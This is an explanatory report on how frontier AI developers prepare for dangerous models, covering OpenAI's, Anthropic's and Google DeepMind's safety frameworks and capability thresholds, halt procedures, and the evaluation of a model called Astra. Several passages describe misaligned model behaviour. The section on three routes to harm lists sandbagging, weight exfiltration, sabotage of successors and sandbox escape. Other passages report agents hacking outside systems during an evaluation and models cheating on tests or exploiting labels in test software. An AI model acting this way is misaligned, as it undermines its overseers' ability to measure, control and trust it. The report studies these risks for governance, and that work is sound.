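# What preparedness for advanced AI requires of developers: criteria for safety, security and governance

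## What does it mean for an AI developer to be prepared?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, help with research and work as agents, taking long series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line, under little supervision. The same abilities can help a criminal break into a network or a novice make a weapon, and a model working as an agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. A developer is prepared if it can find out what its models can do, protect both the models and the world in proportion to those abilities, and notice when something goes wrong and stop.

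Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the steps the company will take when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The central element they share is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are any technical or organisational measures that make severe harm less likely. But a framework is effective only if the company has the people, tools and habits to carry it out, and what these must cover depends on how a model is developed.

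### From training run to release

A model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the others, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

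The first stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the right prediction slightly more likely. This occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from making models larger, but recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from giving models more computing power at the time of use. A model's abilities can therefore change considerably after pretraining, the largest and most expensive run, and a test from the end of that stage soon goes out of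 date.

Then the company starts using the model itself, which is called internal deployment and often begins long before the public hears of the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Release comes in degrees, from limited access like this to publishing the model's weights, after which nobody can recall the model. A release usually comes with a system card, the developer's report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

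### Three routes to severe harm

Theft of the model's weights is the first risk to arise, as soon as training has produced weights worth stealing. The risk lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights secret. A thief can train away the model's safety measures and run it without any of the developer's defences.

Anyone with access to an AI model can misuse it to cause harm. Most discussion of misuse concerns the public after release, and there is some reason for this focus. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But employees get access first, and some of them work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. As Delaney and colleagues point out,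 a malicious insider therefore has a stronger tool than any customer. Fewer outsiders are also watching how the insider uses it.

The remaining route is unauthorised action by the model itself. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend or authorise. The opportunity for such actions arises when the model gets tools, which may be as early as reinforcement learning. It grows in internal deployment, where the model may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the tests meant to judge it. The model could deliberately underperform in a test, copy its weights to an outside machine, or corrupt the training of its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a sufficiently powerful model might escape before its training finishes.

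The seriousness of this last route has been disputed, and the evidence has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported that misaligned agents had already attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. The same paper warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which companies hand AI research to a misaligned model that passes its faults on to increasingly capable successors. Unlike the attempted hacks, this cycle is still a forecast, but companies are already meeting its first condition by delegating research to agents.

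Harm can therefore occur through all three routes before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the same three as harms that can precede public deployment. A developer that waits until launch to run its checks leaves the preceding weeks or months uncovered.

### The early lists

In spring 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI could find no independent effort to set out best practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. So they wrote down 50 candidate practices and sent them to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that every practice had a positive average score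 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9, and notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4.

The consensus is weaker than those figures suggest. The median respondent took 11 minutes over the whole survey. The statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspected had raised agreement, and they gave no date by which a company should act. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would give up to see the proposals adopted. In hindsight, the most interesting result is that the proposal for companies to treat internal deployments much like external ones ranked 45th of the 50 statements, with an average score of 1.0.

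Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy and one of the survey's respondents, discussed what a company would need to act against its own commercial interest. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, he starts with research on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), strong security and shared standards. To prepare for hard decisions, he writes, a company should have a legal form that lets its directors put the public before shareholders, and should warn employees and investors that it may one day hold back a profitable product. It should also discuss in advance when it would stop training more powerful models, and whom it would tell.

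Two more lists followed in the autumn of 2024. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024) on 3 September. He warned that it did not commit the company to anything and that most colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Bowman ties each task to the capability of the company's best models. Before those models can replace people in any remote job, the company should be able to protect its weights from all but the most sophisticated state attackers, be able to show that its safeguards survive expert attempts to break them, and have prepared to pause. In *What AI companies should do*, published on 21 October, Stein-Perlman (2024) adds deadlines and budgets for some of the same items. He writes that a company should be ready before 2027 to activate, within about three months, defences that can stop the leading states' highest-priority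 operations. He suggests that an acceptable upper limit might be $10 billion to build the defences, $10 billion a year to run them, and a 75% slowdown in research.

Two days later Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, announced plans to leave the company (Fortune, 2024). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. By readiness Brundage meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for general benefit. Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this statement controversial, and treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question. Brundage had told executives and the board where the gaps lay, but the public statement left out those details, which made it hard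 for outsiders to check.

The four lists overlap heavily. All of them include looking for dangerous abilities, guarding models, involving some outsiders, and being ready to stop. They differ on internal use, which the survey's respondents ranked near the bottom. Stein-Perlman puts it near the top, arguing that a scheming model would most likely escape while working inside the company. They also differ on competition. Bowman calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the preparatory period, subject to demanding safety constraints, because a company that falls behind loses its chance to do useful safety work. Karnofsky also wants careful companies to succeed, but asks them to avoid hype and acceleration. Stein-Perlman accepts that the measures would make a company less competitive, and would have a responsible company adopt them even if no other company does. Bowman worked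 at Anthropic, and Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked there too and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties made the argument for keeping up easy for them to accept, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Capabilities, processes and institutions

The lists mix requirements of different kinds, and a company can meet one kind while failing another.

A company's capabilities are what it is able to do. One example is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting and further training. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do, and without enough elicitation they will miss a great deal. Elicitation takes skilled staff and computing time, so a company cannot gain this capability just by deciding to have it.

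Processes are the steps a company follows every time, even when nobody is worried. For example, Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. In the report, the developer argues how much risk the model poses and why. Institutions determine who makes decisions and who provides oversight. One practice in the 2023 survey was an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. An external assessor is an organisation outside the company that does related work by examining its models, safeguards or conduct.

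Trouble is likely in the gaps between the three. Monitoring is the automated or human review of a model's actions and written reasoning, so that someone can stop harmful activity. A company may, for example, know how to monitor its agents and still leave the monitor off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quoted the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with leading staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Their remark is testimony without a count of cases, but it describes a failure of process that better technology would not fix. Institutions can also lapse. When Brundage left, OpenAI distributed the AGI readiness team among its other teams.

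### Three grades of evidence

An outsider who asks whether a company has any of these things will meet evidence of very different strength. The chapters that follow sort it into three grades:

1. A written commitment: the company has stated that it will do the thing.
2. A control in operation: the thing exists and works in the company's daily business, and records or outside observers confirm it.
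3. A control tested under pressure: it has held when someone tried hard to defeat it, or when using it cost the company something.

One promise a developer can make is to be able to halt a training run. Experts surveyed in 2023 supported the idea, giving a score of 1.6 to pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are discovered. Having an emergency plan and practising it scored the same. Respondents from the labs gave the pause 1.4 and the others gave it 1.9, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Written commitments to pause are easy to find. For example, Bowman writes that under Anthropic's 2024 framework, the company would pause deployment or further scaling if it could not demonstrably bring a model's risk under control.

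A company can easily write such a sentence and later change it. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. That same week the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the grades that seven experts had given nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed*, summed up the institute's findings as an industry reversing its own red lines. Commitments still have some force. Karnofsky thought that even a non-binding commitment makes the right decision more likely when profit favors a different one, and California now requires developers to follow the plans they publish, although it sets no minimum for what the plans contain. Bowman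 sets a demanding standard for a framework: if a rival adopted it and had it applied by someone who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense, it should still make that rival behave safely, or at least fail publicly.

A safety halt counts as a control in operation only if the danger level is fixed beforehand, the test result reaches the right person in time, and someone has the authority to give the order. Stopping the chips is easier, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals, and engineers stop and restart large runs when hardware fails or training becomes unstable. Hastings-Woodhouse worked out a halt protocol for a hypothetical project under the US government. Both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency pause, and at set checkpoints work continues only if the team makes a positive case that it is safe to continue. Most of this would also apply to a company. An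 assessor could ask to see the procedure, the names of the people with the power to call a halt, and the record of past checkpoints.

An unannounced drill would show how long a company takes to halt a training run after an alarm, and whether the person on call answers the phone. It would reveal less about the company's willingness to stop under commercial pressure, because the run can restart that afternoon. The strongest evidence of that willingness would be a real halt, prompted by a worrying test result, of a run the company badly wanted to finish while a competitor was about to launch. Bowman acknowledges that a pause could threaten a company's survival in the worst case, and argues that planning for one might let the company recover from damage to its finances and morale that would otherwise be fatal.

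The grades measure how much reason an outsider has to believe in a safeguard, not whether it is strong enough. A company could rehearse a halt every month but set the danger level so high that it never orders one. A low grade also doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the details of defences against insiders in confidence, because publishing them would help a malicious employee get around them. Test results also become outdated, since a control that worked against last year's model may not work against this year's.

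## Which capabilities should trigger stronger protection?

Strong safeguards can delay a launch, use computing power, and frustrate customers whose requests are refused. No company applies its strictest measures to every model, so each has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify them, preferably before a model is ready for release. Developers record that decision in a safety framework. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025.

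### From threat model to decision

A framework starts from a threat model, a plausible chain of events that leads from an AI model to severe harm. The threat model identifies who would cause the harm, what stops them today, and what the AI model would add. Most of the policies cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research is an indirect danger, because it could bring on the others faster than a company can prepare for them.

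The company then turns the threat model into a capability threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, traces the main paths to severe harm and looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. The resulting threshold is usually a sentence or two long. The company can't safely test it by letting the harm happen, so it uses proxy evaluations, such as expert questions, simulated tasks or supervised laboratory trials. If the results suggest that a model has crossed the threshold, the company has to add safeguards that block the paths in the threat model. Someone then weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, add more protection or stop.

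METR's comparison of twelve company policies shows that some leave out parts of this chain. All twelve describe some safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights, but three (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, eight for halting development, and only seven state that the company intends to draw out a model's full ability during tests. That last gap matters most, because an ability that the tests miss triggers none of the later steps.

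### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, deals only with severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller harms fall to the company's other policies. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

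1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm at the end of the path meets the definition above.
4. Net new: nobody could already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills, using tools such as those available in 2021.
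5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could undo it.

OpenAI found that three categories met its criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies five others as "Research Categories", without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

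Each tracked category has two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical threats, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human intervention.

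In cybersecurity, a High model can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In self-improvement, a High model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A Critical model can fully automate AI research.

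A High rating in any category requires security controls against theft and intrusion. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that could break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring might leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

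Oddly, a High rating for self-improvement requires only the security controls, even though a model that works as every researcher's assistant would have wide access to the company's code and experiments, where a misaligned model could do the most damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. It called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. OpenAI partly covers this gap elsewhere in the framework, where it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to a High or Critical rating in any category.

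### The first model at the Critical level

Version 2 contains detailed security practices and example safeguards for High models, but nothing comparable for Critical ones. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. Halting development is a reasonable placeholder, since a company that doesn't know how to handle a capability has good reason not to build it. But OpenAI decides what would meet a Critical standard, and the framework sets no minimum.

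OpenAI had to apply this instruction in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter isolation for research systems, monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and a demand for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

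On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company launched the model two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not published the new framework by early December 2026, and the April 2025 text was still its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes OpenAI's current protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. It is not a version 3 of the framework with new thresholds.

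Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads the word "halt". After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. It also specified safeguards publicly, though in blog posts and a system card instead of the framework. But it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The framework doesn't specify whether a halt should begin when the company can no longer rule out a Critical capability or only when it confirms one. The new protections were substantial, but OpenAI settled the standard while a valuable model was waiting for release, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

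### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), from April, sets out four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

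The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

Anthropic has since changed its threshold for novel weapons. In April it covered systems that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May, revised this "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company terms, summarises the new test as whether the model could functionally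 replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, but the new threshold appears higher, since a model could greatly help a competent team long before it could replace the best specialists.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, in which Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference.

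Version 3.0 described the speed-up as compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 rules out that interpretation, because doubling one input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because progress compounds, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

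The definition is now clear but still hard to apply. It compares actual progress with the progress that would have occurred if AI had contributed little to AI research, which nobody can observe once every researcher works with AI. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in the version of the policy then in force. But it acknowledged that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

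OpenAI avoids part of this problem by using a fixed baseline. Its Critical level for self-improvement applies if a model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders could check a fixed baseline more easily. However, a fivefold acceleration is a late warning, and OpenAI itself labels it a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and either indicator is enough for a Critical rating.

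Anthropic may have changed its wording again. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute was criticising the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

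Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version in METR's comparison, groups them under misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small increase in the chance of a huge attack can count as much as a large increase in the chance of a smaller one.

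| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.1 with the May 2026 revision | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or completes production unaided | Helps people with basic training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Higher threshold: replaces top specialists in developing novel weapons | Adds expected harm at severe scale by helping people with low to medium resources |
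| Cyberattack | High and Critical levels | No separate threshold | Covered under misuse |
| Automated AI research | High: a capable assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 pace | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Covered under machine learning research |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | No separate threshold | Covered |
| Action by a misaligned model | Studied in Research Categories | Sabotage threshold | Covered under misalignment |

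### A worked example: the novice and the pathogen

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at solving laboratory problems. In the threat model, someone with a basic scientific education wants to cause mass casualties with a known pathogen but lacks the practical knowledge to produce it. The model might supply that knowledge and help the person get past mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt.

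Under its framework, OpenAI tests whether the model can provide sensitive information at five stages, from the original idea to the release of the agent. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI sets warning scores for the automated tests in advance, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders.

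Suppose the model exceeds the warning scores, but nobody has watched novices try to use it in a laboratory. The group can conclude that the model is High, or it can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI has been close to this position. According to METR, it judged that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

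If the group rates the model High, OpenAI has to apply its High security controls and show that its safeguards deal with every plausible known route to the harm. It can argue that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitoring will catch attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model.

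Anthropic's threshold describes almost the same person, such as someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. But to meet it, a model must significantly help that person both obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline year. A fixed year is useful because without one, a company could present each new model as only a small step beyond the last and never reach the threshold.

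Anthropic's response is more concrete than OpenAI's. It promises to keep its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for this purpose. It also promises access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, continued searches for ways around the defences, and several security controls. The minimum standard is therefore an existing system, which people outside the company can test by attacking it.

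Anthropic has also tried to improve the attacks it uses to test its own safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding weaknesses, which the company compared with its bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to do the same. The bounties targeted its biological weapons classifiers and ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. In October, Anthropic said it had met its goal of matching or exceeding their results.

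Beyond these measures, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that neither use of its model nor theft of the model's weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

### What counts as sufficient

The central requirement of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not say how small the remaining risk must be or how confident the company must be in its estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, without any stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced version 2 as having stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means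 in practice. Version 2 does require a more orderly argument, in which staff list the routes to harm, match each one with safeguards and choose a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but the published text contains none of those thresholds.

The Astra release shows the difficulty. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one of several layers of defence. But readers of the framework cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough, or whether OpenAI would have held the model back at 80%.

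OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons for leaving this open. OpenAI notes that many of the safeguard techniques it lists still need research, and it doesn't want its examples to become a fixed checklist. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will make it safe. It therefore asks developers to make a strong case for safety instead of following a fixed set of measures. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, so it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

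These reasons are convincing for capability thresholds. Any test can become outdated within months, and a company that tied its duties to a single score could comply with its policy and still miss the danger. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR points out, and accept that risk in exchange for clarity.

The reasons are weaker for safeguards. A company can state in advance what kind of attacker its defences must withstand, with what resources and for how long, and leave the choice of defences open. OpenAI's appendix suggests suitable metrics, including how often expert attackers succeed with a given level of resources and how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered weakness. OpenAI would only need to add the values that count as a pass.

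### Persuasion and other untracked risks

Version 1 of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on version 2, the Critical level covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2 dropped the category because, OpenAI said, persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to address persuasion through rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

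This is a fair description of ordinary propaganda, which existed long before 2021 and societies can often counter over time. The commentary's author argues that OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible", but doubts that the threat will stay that way, partly because a sufficiently persuasive model might also win over other AI systems. Google DeepMind evidently considers the danger measurable enough to cover, since it tracks harmful manipulation. OpenAI has also taken up harmful manipulation again, alongside loss of control, in the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* it published in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. But the Preparedness Framework, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as defining OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, still has no threshold for persuasion.

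The commentary complains more broadly about "unknown unknowns", which version 1 treated as a separate category of threat. Under version 2, OpenAI revises the framework when it learns of a new danger. This sensibly avoids spending effort on vague fears, but it works only if the company has time to react after noticing a danger and before it causes harm.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that this time may be short. According to OpenAI, agents compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Version 2 required safeguards against misaligned models with High cyber capability, but it tied them to large-scale internal deployment, and the incident happened during a test. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools, and the company extended it only after the incident.

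## How does a developer find out what its models can do?

A developer can gather several kinds of indirect evidence about a model's dangerous abilities. The cheapest is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer gives the model and marks. In an expert-led assessment, specialists set the model to work on a realistic problem, often for many hours, and check what it produces. A human trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. The developer can also observe how much of the real work the model does when it is in use.

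### What an easy test can settle

If a model fails a task that is clearly easier than the dangerous one, despite a serious effort to help it succeed, the developer can rule the danger out. Passing the easier task proves much less, because the dangerous task involves obstacles that the test left out. Only a hard and realistic test can show that a model has the dangerous ability.

OpenAI's biology tests of its Astra model illustrate the difference. In one of four tests for Critical ability, which includes helping experts create new threats, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how small changes would affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI gave the model the measured results for about half of the changes, which made the task far more constrained than designing something new. Astra's predictions scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect, against a provisional threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds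 on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The thresholds came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI admits that most of them were difficult to set.

For the High level, which concerns helping novices with known threats, OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions and took its thresholds from the scores of human experts. Astra's training makes it refuse some of these questions, so its raw scores understate what it can do. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

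| Question set | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes the tacit knowledge result from a fail to a pass. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI took the precaution of treating Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

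OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning that models score too well on them for the results to distinguish one model from the next. Saturation is widespread. OpenAI has retired both of its benchmarks for High capability in cybersecurity. In the Astra system card it introduced a new one, on analysing software without its source code, and Astra already solved 99.2% of the problems when given four attempts at each. Evaluators outside the companies have the same trouble. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. A saturated benchmark can't rule out dangerous capabilities, so developers need slower and more expensive evidence just as their models become more dangerous.

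Scores can also mislead when models pick up hints from the test software or break the rules, so someone has to read the transcripts before anyone relies on the scores. OpenAI dropped one protein test partly because some interim versions of its model had used a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave five models simulated hacking tasks with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

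### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The evaluation results were days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. At that stage it had a strong suspicion and some expert opinion, but it could not fully trust the most impressive benchmark result.

The benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. But the flaws were old enough that accounts of them could have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In the transcript of one task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different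 documented flaw, and exploited that one instead. The perfect score may therefore partly reflect memory.

OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it could not have memorized.

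Even the fresh benchmark was easier than what the Critical threshold requires, because it started from flaws that people had already found. So OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

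Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections of the public release and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. Specialists have to check tests like these because a test can easily be less demanding than it looks, as the first browser test was.

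The outside evidence was less clear-cut. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in doing so found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

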